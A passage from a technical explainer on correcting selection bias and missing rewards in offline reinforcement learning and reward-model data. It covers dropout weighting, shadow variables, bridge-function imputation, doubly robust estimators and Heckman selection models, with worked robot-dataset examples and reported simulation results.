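For example, suppose a robot's grip is firm in half of 1,000 attempts and loose in the other half. If a faulty cable cuts the recording just after the gripper closes in 60% of attempts, regardless of the grip, about half of the remaining transitions still show a firm grip. Now suppose an operator instead presses the emergency stop after 60% of loose grips and never after a firm one. The recordings then keep 500 transitions to a firm grip and 200 to a loose one, so a firm grip looks 71% likely. Giving each loose grip a weight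 of 2.5 restores the balance. If the operator stopped the recording after every loose grip, no weight could restore it because there would be no loose grips in the data to weight.

Wang and colleagues put such weights into the Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\eta_{t+1}}{1-\lambda_{t+1}}\;\xi_t\,\delta_t\Big]=0.$$

Here $\eta_{t+1}$ is 1 if recording continued and 0 if it stopped, $\lambda_{t+1}$ is the stopping probability, and $\xi_t$ is a list of features of the state and action. The method approximates $Q^\pi$ as a weighted sum of these features, so solving the equation is much like linear regression.

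The weight depends only on the chance of surviving the current step. Earlier dropout changes which states appear in the data, but the Bellman equation holds separately for each state, so the weight does not need to include the survival chances of earlier steps. This helps keep the weights small. If half the remaining recordings stopped at every step, the weight would be 2, whereas including all the steps would give a weight of 1,024 after ten steps.

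A list of features becomes unmanageable when the state has many dimensions, as a camera image does. Wang and colleagues therefore also describe a weighted form of fitted Q-evaluation, which can use a neural network. This algorithm fits a new $Q$ repeatedly, each time using the previous one, $Q_{k-1}$, to compute its targets. With $n$ episodes of up to $T$ steps, the weighted loss is

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}w_{i,t}\,\big(Q(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})-y_{i,t}\big)^2.$$

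The weight $w_{i,t}$ is $1/(1-\lambda_{i,t+1})$ for a recorded transition and 0 for a missing one. The target $y_{i,t}$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the average of $Q_{k-1}$ over the target policy's actions in the next state. Wang and colleagues use the linear version in their experiments.

### Estimating the weights with a shadow variable

Under nonignorable dropout, a classifier can't simply learn $\lambda$ from the log, because two of its inputs, the reward and the next state, are missing whenever recording stops. Wang and colleagues get around this with a shadow variable $Z_t$, which helps to predict the reward and next state but has no separate link to dropout. They choose the parameters $\psi$ of the dropout model so that

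$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\eta_{t+1}}{1-\lambda_{t+1}(\psi)}-1\Big)\,h(S_t,A_t,Z_t)\Big]=0,$$

where $h$ is a list of quantities that are on record whether or not recording then stopped. With the right weights, the surviving cases reproduce the totals of these quantities for all cases.

The same idea solves the earlier example of 540 labelled successes, 60 labelled failures and 400 blanks. A simple program found a mug in the sink in 432 of the labelled successes, 12 of the labelled failures and 140 of the blanks, or 584 attempts in all. Let $w_1$ be the weight of a labelled success and $w_0$ the weight of a labelled failure. The weighted cases must add up to 1,000 attempts and 584 mugs:

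$$540\,w_1+60\,w_0=1000,\qquad 432\,w_1+12\,w_0=584.$$

The solution is $w_1=1.19$ and $w_0=6$, which gives a success rate of 64%, as before. These weights imply that successes had an 84% chance of being labelled and failures only 17%.

Wang and colleagues fit the dropout model in two ways. The parametric version assumes a complete formula for $\lambda$, such as a logistic one. The semi-parametric version assumes a formula only for the effect of the missing reward and next state, and lets the recorded variables affect dropout in any smooth way.

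### Tests with known and unknown dropout

Wang and colleagues simulated data in which recording was more likely to stop after a high reward. The chance of stopping at each step was typically about 10% at a reward of 0 and 17% at a reward of 2. They generated 250 datasets for each setting. The table gives results for 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

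| Dropout | Estimate | Average bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete-case | −0.040 | 0.97 |
| Ignorable | Complete-case | −0.029 | 0.94 |
| Nonignorable | Complete-case | −0.614 | 0.82 |
| Nonignorable | Weighted, parametric | −0.023 | 0.94 |
| Nonignorable | Weighted, semi-parametric | 0.003 | 0.93 |

With 500 episodes, the complete-case bias was about the same, but coverage fell to 0.90 because the larger sample gave narrower intervals around the wrong value. Weighting reduced precision only slightly, probably because few weights were much above 1.2. When dropout depended half as strongly on the reward, the complete-case bias was −0.307.

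These estimates were too low because high-reward cases were missing, whereas a success filter removes low-reward cases and pushes estimates up. The weights can correct either error, as long as some of the under-represented cases remain in the data.

Wang and colleagues also analysed records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. About 72% of patients had incomplete records for the first 48 hours. They excluded the few who died in that time and treated early discharge as dropout. Healthier patients tend to leave early, so high rewards go missing here too. Weighting raised the estimated values of four treatment policies, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors between 0.33 and 0.61. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell from this analysis whether the corrected estimates are better.

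For the second analysis, the researchers simulated dropout by removing later steps from 4,490 complete patient records, so they could compare each method's estimates with those from the full data. In the simulation, a patient with good readings for oxygen, heart rate and breathing had a 31% chance of dropping out in each four-hour step if fully or nearly fully conscious, and 9% otherwise. With the complete records, the estimated values of the four policies ranged from 1.08 to 2.37. The complete-case estimates were 0.57 to 0.72 lower, while the weighted estimates were within 0.09. Both methods ranked the policies in the same order as the full data did, since dropout lowered all the values by similar amounts.

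This test favoured the method because the fitted dropout model used the same variables as the formula that created the dropout. The standard errors of the weighted estimates, 0.50 to 0.80, were far larger than the remaining errors. Neither analysis involved a robot or a learned reward model.

### Filling in rewards from the next state

Wei and colleagues consider a milder case, in which the log contains every state and action but lacks some rewards. The chance of recording a reward may depend on the state, the action and the reward itself. They use the next state as the shadow variable and fill in the missing rewards instead of weighting the recorded ones.

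They fill them in with a bridge function $b_t$, which computes a substitute reward from the state, the action and the next state. It must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,r)\,b_t(s,a,s')=r$$

for every state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, where $s'$ runs over the possible next states. (With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.)

For each possible true reward, the substitute must be right on average. In the mug example, the program's verdict can play the part of the next state. It finds a mug after 80% of successes and 20% of failures, so the bridge has to satisfy

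$$0.8\,b(\text{mug})+0.2\,b(\text{no mug})=1,\qquad 0.2\,b(\text{mug})+0.8\,b(\text{no mug})=0.$$

The solution is $b(\text{mug})=4/3$ and $b(\text{no mug})=-1/3$. Neither value is a possible reward for a single attempt, but their average over the blanks is correct. Of the 400 blanks, 35% show a mug, so the average substitute reward over all 400 is $0.35\times4/3-0.65\times1/3=0.25$. This again gives an overall success rate of 64%.

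Ordinary imputation would predict each missing reward from similar labelled attempts. Among the labelled attempts, 97% of those with a mug in the sink succeeded, compared with 69% of those without one. Applying these rates to the unlabelled attempts would give a success rate of 79% for those attempts and 86% for the whole dataset. Both figures are too high because the labelled attempts over-represent successes. The bridge avoids this by using how often a mug appears after successes and how often one appears after failures, which selection on the reward does not change.

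For a task with several steps, Wei and colleagues use an algorithm called Proximal FQE (FQE is fitted Q-evaluation). It starts at the last step and works backwards, doing the following at each step:

1. Fit the bridge function to the transitions with recorded rewards.
2. Fill in each missing reward with the value of the bridge function, and leave the recorded rewards as they are.
3. Add the estimated value of the next state, which is zero after the last step.
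4. Fit $Q_t$ to these sums, then average it over the target policy's actions to get $V_t$.

The policy's estimated value is the average of $V_1$ over the starting states. The target policy may also depend on whether the previous reward was recorded. For example, a doctor might treat a patient more cautiously when a test result is missing.

Fitting the bridge is the hard part because its defining equation concerns an average over next states, but a log with continuous states usually contains only one next state for each combination of state, action and reward. Squaring the error for that one next state would also penalise random variation in next states. Wei and colleagues instead train a second function to find combinations where the bridge's errors do not average to zero, while training the bridge to bring those averages to zero.

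The method assumes positivity and that the next state is a valid and complete shadow variable. If all the labelled attempts were successes, only the first of the two mug equations would remain. A bridge equal to 1 everywhere would satisfy that equation, and using it would fill in every missing reward as a success.

For their error bound, Wei and colleagues also assume that the target policy resembles the behaviour policy, and that the two become more alike at later steps. Even then, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

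The method also requires a record of the state after each missing reward. If the dataset lacks reward labels but still has the videos, a camera frame from after the missing reward can serve as the next state. If the whole episode is missing, the dataset has no next state for computing a substitute reward and no row to put it in.

### How well the filled-in rewards work

Wei and colleagues made low rewards more likely to go missing, as a success filter does. They compared Proximal FQE with four other methods: ordinary fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on the recorded rewards, a weighted version of FQE, ordinary imputation, and a method based on importance sampling, which reweights episodes to match the target policy.

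In simulations with eight steps and about 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing, Proximal FQE had the lowest mean squared error at every sample size from 64 to 2,048 episodes. Its error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the errors of ordinary fitted Q-evaluation and the weighted version levelled off. The differences were larger in longer tasks. With 32 steps and only 20% of rewards missing, the error of ordinary imputation exceeded 100 million, because mistakes at each step fed into the next. The differences were smaller with a simpler, nearly linear reward, and ordinary imputation and importance sampling were competitive when 80% of those rewards were missing.

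They also tested the methods on 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and hid some of the rewards. The reference column in the table shows the value estimated from all the rewards. This value changes with the missing rate because the target policy lowers its doses after a missing reward.

| Rewards missing | Reference | Proximal FQE | Weighted | Recorded rewards only | Ordinary imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
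| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

Importance sampling gave estimates in the thousands, some of them negative. Proximal FQE came closest to the reference at every missing rate and was nearly exact with 20% missing. At 80%, its estimate was more than double the reference, although Wei and colleagues describe it as close even under severe missingness. The reported standard error at 80% was only 0.03, so a user would have had no warning that the estimate was off by 2.66.

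The test should have been easy. The reward was the fall in a patient's organ-failure score from one step to the next, and that score was among the 48 recorded features of the state. Subtracting consecutive scores would have recovered every missing reward, so a perfect bridge function existed. The errors at high missing rates therefore probably come from the difficulty of training the networks. A robot's camera images may give much weaker evidence about the reward than these patient records did.

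Wei and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' method. They first fitted a bridge function, then used its output in place of the true reward to predict which rewards were missing. The poor results in the weighted column are therefore not a direct test of the original method.

Bridge functions are also useful when the reward is recorded but other information is missing. *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to learn policies for single-step decisions when some records lack the decision's context.

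### Combining weights with predictions

Weighting requires a correct model of inclusion, and imputation requires a correct model of the outcome. A doubly robust estimator uses both and needs only one of them to be correct. When selection is ignorable, the standard form is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m(X_i)+\frac{D_i}{p(X_i)}\big(Y_i-m(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $m(X)$ is the predicted outcome and $p(X)$ the estimated inclusion probability. The estimator starts from a prediction for every case and then corrects it using the weighted errors on the cases with known outcomes.

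Suppose a robot attempts an easy task 500 times and succeeds in 90% of the attempts, then attempts a hard task 500 times and succeeds in 30%. Its overall success rate is 60%. The operators label 80% of the easy attempts and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of outcome, so the success rate among labelled attempts is 78%. An analyst who wrongly predicts 0.78 for every attempt but uses the correct inclusion probabilities gets a correction of −0.18, which gives 0.60. An analyst who wrongly assumes that every attempt had a 50% chance of being labelled but correctly predicts 0.9 for easy attempts and 0.3 for hard ones gets a correction of zero, which also gives 0.60. An analyst who makes both mistakes gets 0.78.

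*On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* points out that double robustness is harder to achieve when selection is nonignorable, because the mean may not be identifiable. Miao and colleagues assume a valid shadow variable and split the problem into three models. The first describes the outcomes of the recorded cases, and the second gives the inclusion probability at a baseline outcome. The third, the odds-ratio model, describes how the odds of being missing change with the outcome. In the mug example, those odds are 27 times higher for a failure than for a success. Their doubly robust estimator needs the odds-ratio model and at least one of the other two to be correct.

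A simulation tested this on 1,000 datasets of 1,500 cases each, with 40% to 45% of outcomes missing. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true mean.

| Models | Weighting | Outcome predictions | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Inclusion model wrong | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Both wrong | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

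Miao and colleagues recommend the doubly robust estimator, and using it did not reduce coverage in these simulations. They tested it on a single outcome per case, not on episodes with many steps. Reinforcement learning also has doubly robust estimators, which combine a value function with importance sampling. These correct for the difference between the behaviour policy and the target policy, so they do not by themselves deal with missing records.

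### Weighting towards high returns

Some papers on offline reinforcement learning weight episodes in the opposite direction, giving more weight to the successful ones. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, do this to get a better policy from a dataset in which most episodes are poor. Many offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, so poor data hold them back. Sampling good episodes more often has the same effect as having had a better behaviour policy. The weight of episode $i$ is

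$$w_i\propto\exp\big(G_i/\alpha\big),$$

where $G_i$ is the episode's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards.

They tested this on simulated locomotion tasks by mixing 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of episodes from a good policy into data from a random one. Training with their weights outperformed both uniform sampling and training on only the best 10% of episodes. With 5% to 10% of good episodes, the algorithms performed about as well as they did on expert data alone. On 30 standard datasets, which contain more good episodes, the weights made little difference.

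Hong and colleagues warn that weights based on returns can bias estimates of a policy's value when outcomes are partly random, because lucky episodes get extra weight. Their theory therefore assumes a deterministic environment. A second version of the weights allows for random starting states by subtracting the expected return for each starting state. In tests with random transitions, both versions still produced better policies than uniform sampling, though the tests covered only simple control tasks and one algorithm.

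When used to estimate values, these weights act like a looser success filter. With $\alpha=0.5$, a success counts $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as a failure, which on average has the same effect as keeping every success and 13.5% of failures. The weights would raise the apparent success rate in the file of 600 successes and 80 failures from 88% to 98%, when the true rate is 60%. They could bias estimates even from a complete dataset. In the two-route choice, a value function fitted with these weights would give the fast route 0.62 and the safe route 0.58, although the safe route is worth more than twice as much.

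## Heckman's selection model applied to reward learning

Under nonignorable selection, the weighting and imputation methods relied on a shadow variable. Economists more often use a selection instrument, a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome, and add an assumption about the distribution of unrecorded factors. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) developed the standard version to study women's wages. (Most authors cite the 1979 journal publication.) Of the 1,735 married women in his survey, only 812 had worked in the year he studied, so the rest had no wage to record. If unrecorded talents raise both a woman's wage and her chance of working, the recorded wages are too high to represent all women. Heckman adds that analysts can cause the same bias by choosing which cases to keep, as the curator of a robot dataset does.

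The parts of his model carry over to reward learning as follows.

| Wage study | Reward dataset |
|---|---|
| A woman in the survey | An attempt by the robot |
| Her wage | The attempt's score |
| Having a job | Operators kept and scored the attempt |
| Schooling and work experience | Features of the instruction and video |
| Young children at home | A selection instrument, such as the shift |
| Unrecorded talents | Anything operators noticed that the features miss |

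The model has two equations. The outcome equation gives the score of every attempt, including those that nobody scored:

$$Y_i=X_i^\top\beta+\varepsilon_i.$$

The selection equation gives the decision to keep an attempt:

$$D_i=1\ \text{ if }\ W_i^\top\theta+u_i>0,\ \text{ and }\ D_i=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The list $W_i$ contains the features $X_i$ and the instrument. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ and $u_i$ stand for unrecorded causes of the score and the decision, respectively. Heckman assumes that they are jointly normal, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and 1 and correlation $\rho$. The textbook chapter *Sample selection* explains that the 1 is only a convention, because doubling everything in the selection equation would not change which attempts the operators keep.

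If $\rho=0$, selection is ignorable given the recorded variables. If $\rho$ is positive, the operators tend to keep attempts that went better than their features predict.

### The bias as a missing variable

Joint normality makes it possible to calculate the bias. It implies that $\varepsilon_i=\rho\sigma u_i+v_i$, where $v_i$ is independent of $u_i$ and averages zero. The operators keep an attempt when $u_i>-W_i^\top\theta$, so among kept attempts the average of $\varepsilon_i$ is $\rho\sigma$ times the average of a standard normal variable above that cut-off. Therefore

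$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid X_i,W_i,D_i=1]=X_i^\top\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(W_i^\top\theta),\qquad \lambda(a)=\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The function $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio. (It has nothing to do with the stopping probability $\lambda$ in the dropout model.) Its denominator is the inclusion probability. The ratio is close to zero for attempts that operators almost always keep, and it grows without limit as the inclusion probability falls.

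Suppose a robot has a true mean score of 3 on both wiping tables and folding napkins, and let $\rho=0.6$ and $\sigma=1$. Operators keep 90% of the table attempts but only 20% of the napkin attempts, because napkin videos take longer to score.

| Task | Inclusion probability | Mills ratio | Inflation | Mean kept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.12 | 3.12 |
| Napkins | 0.2 | 1.400 | 0.84 | 3.84 |

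A reward model trained on the kept scores would rate napkin folding 0.72 higher than table wiping. Ordinary regression makes this error because it omits the Mills term, which is why Heckman describes selection bias as an omitted-variable problem. The omission distorts rankings when the probability of keeping an attempt varies with its features. If the operators kept every kind of attempt at the same rate, it would raise all scores by the same amount and leave their order intact.

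Heckman also points out that selection can make variables with no effect on the outcome appear to predict it in the kept data. For example, women with young children might seem to earn less, or more, only because having children changes which women work. Likewise, a reward model might learn to give higher scores to videos from a laboratory that differs from others only in uploading few of its videos.

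### Fitting the model

In the first step of Heckman's estimator, the analyst fits a probit regression to all the attempts, including the unscored ones, to predict each attempt's inclusion probability as $\Phi(W_i^\top\theta)$. The analyst then uses the fit to compute a Mills ratio for each kept attempt. The second step is an ordinary regression of the kept scores on $X_i$ and the Mills ratio, whose coefficient estimates $\rho\sigma$. To score a new attempt, the analyst uses $X_i^\top\beta$ without the Mills term, because the new attempt has not gone through selection.

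The calculation is short for the laboratory that randomly assigned attempts to a day shift and a night shift. At their scoring rates of 80% and 40%, the Mills ratios are 0.35 and 0.97, so the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu+0.35\,\rho\sigma=0.87,\qquad \mu+0.97\,\rho\sigma=0.96.$$

The solution is $\rho\sigma=0.15$ and $\mu=0.82$. Without assuming a normal distribution, the same data gave only an interval for $\mu$, from 0.70 to 0.90. The assumption matters little here, even though rewards that cannot exceed 1 are not normal. If the inflation rose linearly as inclusion fell, $\mu$ would be 0.825 instead of 0.819. The difference is small because the day shift had scored most of its attempts, so the model does not have to extrapolate far.

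The two tasks are a much harder case, because the task determines both the expected score and the inclusion probability. The second step must estimate three unknowns (the two true means and $\rho\sigma$) from only two numbers, the mean scores of the kept data for each task, so different values of $\rho\sigma$ fit perfectly. Napkin folding is better by 0.72 if $\rho\sigma=0$, the tasks are equal if $\rho\sigma=0.6$, and table wiping is better by 0.72 if $\rho\sigma=1.2$.

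The alternative to two steps is to estimate everything at once by maximum likelihood. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, write the log-likelihood in a form equivalent to

$$\ell=\sum_{D_i=0}\log\Phi(-W_i^\top\theta)+\sum_{D_i=1}\left[\log\frac{\phi(e_i)}{\sigma}+\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{W_i^\top\theta+\rho e_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)\right],\qquad e_i=\frac{Y_i-X_i^\top\beta}{\sigma}.$$

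In the joint fit, an unscored attempt contributes to the likelihood the probability that the operators would leave it out. A scored attempt contributes the density of its score times the probability that they would keep an attempt with that score. The joint fit uses the shape of the kept scores as well as their averages, so it can give an answer even for the two tasks, but that answer depends entirely on the assumption of normality. It is also more precise than the two-step method if the model is correct. According to Heckman, a two-step fit cost \$15 of computer time in 1976 and a joint fit cost \$700. Cost no longer matters, but the two-step method still works in some cases where the joint fit fails.

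One such case is a filter that keeps an attempt exactly when its score passes a threshold. The unrecorded causes of the score and of selection are then identical, so $\rho=1$. When Toomet and Henningsen simulated this, the joint method failed to converge, and the two-step method estimated an impossible correlation of 1.15. A model built for a known threshold is a better choice here. Heckman's model suits looser selection, such as when operators score whatever catches their attention or users rate some of a chatbot's answers.

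### Finding an instrument

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) suggests that machine-learning datasets contain natural instruments, including the sensor, site, annotator or batch that produced each case. A storage quota could be another. All of these could fail as instruments in a robotics laboratory.

| Candidate | Why it changes what people keep | How it could also affect the score |
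|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Some annotators skip more attempts | Annotators who skip more may also be stricter |
| Site | Some laboratories upload less | Robots, lighting and tasks differ between sites |
| Batch | Staff are short in some weeks | A later batch may come from a better policy |
| Camera | A faulty one loses recordings | A policy that relies on it performs worse |
| Storage quota | A full disk forces deletions | Disks fill fastest in weeks of long, hard tasks |

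Randomly assigning attempts to annotators would stop anyone from getting all the easy ones, but strict annotators would still give lower scores. The laboratory could have one person decide which attempts to keep and another score them, so that the first person's strictness wouldn't affect the scores.

Creating an instrument is safer than finding one. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) describes how DiNardo and colleagues created one for Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment, by randomly varying how intensively the survey team followed up with each participant. A chatbot developer could similarly pick users at random to see a rating request either once or three times. Unlike an audit sample, this method doesn't require a response from everyone selected. It would fail if repeated requests annoyed users into giving lower ratings.

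Software can also search for variables to exclude. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, start with all the features that predict selection and learn which to include in the outcome equation. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations, so they learn a probability of including each feature instead of trying every set. They adjust these probabilities to reduce prediction error on the cases with known outcomes. They then draw candidate sets, check whether the estimated error correlation falls in a range the user considers plausible, and choose among the sets by fit.

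Mai and Wu report that their method predicts better than other regression methods on real datasets. However, accurate predictions for kept cases cannot prove that an excluded feature has no effect on the missing outcomes, so someone who understands how the laboratory works still has to judge whether excluding that feature makes sense.

### The Mills coefficient as a test

A coefficient on the Mills ratio that differs clearly from zero is evidence of nonignorable selection. The textbook chapter *Endogenous Sample Selection* presents this test as an advantage of Heckman's method, but adds that the test requires jointly normal errors. The test also requires a correct outcome equation and a valid instrument.

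An instrument that directly affects reward can hide selection completely. If tired operators on the night shift lowered the robot's true mean reward by 0.09, the mean reward of the kept attempts would be 0.87 on both shifts, and the estimated Mills coefficient would be zero even though the operators still favoured good attempts.

Heckman's own results show how much the evidence for selection can depend on the other variables in the model. When he took women's past work experience as given in his equation for hours worked, he found little evidence of selection. He then replaced actual experience with predicted experience, reasoning that past and present work share unrecorded causes, and found strong evidence of selection.

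Toomet and Henningsen simulated 1,000 cases with non-normal errors and no instrument. Each case had one of two possible outcomes on record, and the errors in selection were correlated with the errors in both outcomes. The model usually failed to converge. In a run that did converge, neither estimated correlation differed significantly from zero, so the test did not detect the selection. One intercept was estimated at −0.55 with a standard error of 0.06, about nine standard errors from its true value of 0.

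The test is also useless after a strict success filter, because the kept outcomes do not vary and the Mills coefficient is always zero.

### Experiments with neural networks

Howe replaced the linear outcome equation with a neural network and tested how accurately the corrected model estimates its own uncertainty. Each simulated case had one feature $x$ between −3 and 3 and an outcome of $\sin(1.5x)+0.5x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Selection depended on $x$, an instrument and an unrecorded cause correlated with the noise. About half of the 2,000 cases in each training pool had recorded outcomes, and cases with high $x$ were much less likely to have them. Howe varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and ran each setting with eight random seeds.

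The table shows results at a correlation of 0.9, for values of $x$ whose inclusion probability was at most 30%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them. Most methods averaged five networks (an ensemble).

| Method | Instrument | Coverage | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
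| Two-step correction | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Joint model | Yes | 89.1% | about 0 |
| Two-step correction | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint model | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The plain ensemble was overconfident because its five networks all predicted the same biased average, as expected of networks trained only on the successes from the two routes.

Weighting made the bias worse, as the napkin and table example shows. If the robot attempts each task 1,000 times, operators keep 200 napkin attempts, inflated by 0.84, and 900 table attempts, inflated by 0.12. The average inflation is 0.25. Weighting each kept attempt by one over its inclusion probability gives the tasks equal influence, which raises the average inflation to 0.48. Howe's weights were exact for the recorded variables but, unlike the weights that corrected for a known share of kept failures, they ignored the outcome.

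The two-step correction removed almost all of the bias when it had a valid instrument, but failed without one. This comparison overstates the instrument's contribution, because removing the instrument also made selection depend more closely on the hidden cause. With the instrument removed, the plain ensemble's coverage fell to 28.8%.

Without an instrument, the joint model's average prediction was off by more than one standard deviation of the noise. Its intervals still covered 84.7% of outcomes because the five networks disagreed so much that the intervals were wide. Coverage alone would wrongly suggest that the correction had nearly worked.

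The joint model also needed careful training, because a flexible network can learn the selection bias as if it were part of the true relationship, leaving nothing for the correction to explain. Howe prevented this by fixing $\rho$ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds. Without this step, one run estimated the correlation at about 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. He therefore recommends the two-step method as the default.

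Howe also tested the methods on real data about California house prices and wine quality, after hiding half the outcomes with a rule of his own that included an artificial instrument. His main measure here was calibration error, the gap between the intended and actual coverage of intervals. At a correlation of 0.8, the errors for cases that the rule tended to exclude were:

| Method | Houses | Wine |
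|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Exact importance weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Gaussian process | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Two-step correction | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Ensemble trained on complete data | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Some uncorrected methods matched or beat the two-step correction on raw coverage because they widened their intervals everywhere. For example, the Gaussian process covered 98% of outcomes in the well-sampled part of the housing data, where it should have covered 90%. Even training on complete data left noticeable errors on the wine data, whose noise is not normal.

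Howe fitted Heckman's model to published benchmark results, which have gaps because authors choose which datasets to report. He had no instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation went to 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data cannot determine it. In the other fits, the estimates included 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. He presents these results as a warning and suggests page limits or dataset release dates as possible instruments.

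None of these experiments involves reward learning, and no one appears to have published a Heckman correction of a reward model. Based on Howe's results, such a correction would need records of the unscored attempts, a graded score with roughly normal errors, and a good instrument.

### Corrections for search rankings

The nearest existing application is in learning to rank, which trains a system to order search results. Like a preference-based reward model, such a system learns to score items from people's choices, and users care mainly about the resulting order. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) corrects for the fact that users can click only on documents that the old system showed them. The first step uses both shown and unshown documents to predict which ones the system showed. The second predicts clicks on the shown documents,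 with the Mills ratio as an extra feature.

They used search data from Yahoo in which experts had judged each document's relevance. They trained a simple ranker on 1% of the data, used it to rank the documents, and simulated clicks on the top $k$ results, with $k$ from 1 to 30. The chance of a click on a relevant document at position $r$ was $1/r^{\eta}$, so a larger $\eta$ made users favour the top results more. The main competing method weighted clicks by the inverse of this probability but could not account for documents below position $k$.

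On the smaller dataset, the Heckman method ranked relevant documents better than the weighted method at $\eta=0$ and 0.5. Results were mixed at $\eta=1$, and the weighted method did better at 1.5. On the larger dataset, the Heckman method gave relevant documents better average positions at every $\eta$ tested, from 0.5 to 2. Its performance on the smaller dataset also stayed fairly stable as the share of clicks on irrelevant documents rose to 30%, while the other methods got worse.

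These are good results for ranking, but weak evidence that the method corrects for hidden causes. The old ranker chose documents by their recorded features, so selection depended little on unrecorded causes of relevance and was close to ignorable. Ovaisi and colleagues also had no instrument, since both equations used the same features. They kept the Mills term when ranking new documents, although Heckman's logic requires dropping it. The improvement may have come partly from giving a linear model one extra nonlinear feature.

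### When the correction makes estimates worse

*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviewed simulation studies of the two-step method and recommended checking for collinearity first. Collinearity means that one variable in a regression is nearly a weighted sum of the others, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Because the Mills ratio is close to a straight line over much of its range, it adds little new information if both equations use the same features, and its coefficient can take almost any value as long as the other coefficients compensate. Puhani found that when collinearity was present, plain regression on the kept cases was among the most robust of the simple methods. Without collinearity, joint estimation was best, and the two-step method gave reasonable results.

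Toomet and Henningsen ran three simulations of 500 cases each, which show both the problem and a partial answer to it. The table gives the estimates with their standard errors.

| Setting | Slope (true value 1) | Error correlation (true value −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| With an instrument | 0.73 ± 0.16 | −0.54 ± 0.15 |
| No instrument | 1.40 ± 0.45 | −0.13 ± 0.73 |
| No instrument, feature spread over ten times the range | 0.95 ± 0.05 | −0.77 ± 0.09 |

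The last row shows that the method can work without an instrument if the probability of inclusion varies enough. Nearly every case at the high end of the range was in the sample, so selection did not distort the fit there. The model could fit the true line from those cases and extend it to cases that were usually missing.

This reply does not help much with reward models, because it relies on the outcome being linear. A neural network can fit the inflated scores wherever the probability of inclusion is low. Howe's two-step correction failed without an instrument even though his simulated inclusion probabilities ranged from about 5% to 95%.

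In 2007, Michigan began requiring all its students to take a college entrance exam, and the share who took it rose from 64% to 99%. Garlick and Hyman (2022), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, applied various corrections to the earlier, selected scores and compared the results with the nearly complete later scores. They found that accuracy depended on the choice of predictors but not on the choice of correction method. For a robotics laboratory, this suggests that recording more about each attempt may help more than using a better selection model.

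Outside knowledge can also compensate for a weak instrument. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) shows that Heckman's model is a special case of the paper's more general model, and proves that suitable constraints make the estimates more precise under certain conditions. For a robot, a known overall success rate could serve as such a constraint.

### Truncated samples and known cut-offs

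If the curator has deleted the excluded attempts, the probit regression has no cases with $D_i=0$, so nobody can fit the selection equation. Heckman notes that outside information about inclusion probabilities solves this problem. The robot's controller may still have a count of attempts for each site and shift. Dividing the number of kept attempts by this count gives an inclusion rate, and hence a Mills ratio, for each group. The calculation for the day and night shifts used only these quantities.

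Without such counts, an analyst who knows the filter's cut-off can use truncated regression. Lecture notes by Parente illustrate this kind of sample with a fishing net, which catches no fish smaller than its mesh. Suppose a curator kept only episodes scoring above $c$. If the scores are normal around $X_i^\top\beta$, a kept score has the density

$$f(y\mid X_i,\,Y_i>c)=\frac{\phi\big((y-X_i^\top\beta)/\sigma\big)}{\sigma\,\Phi\big((X_i^\top\beta-c)/\sigma\big)}.$$

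The analyst chooses the $\beta$ and $\sigma$ that make the kept scores most likely. This can work because, as *Censored and Truncated Data* explains, removing low values raises the mean and reduces the spread, and for a normal distribution the position of the cut-off determines both changes.

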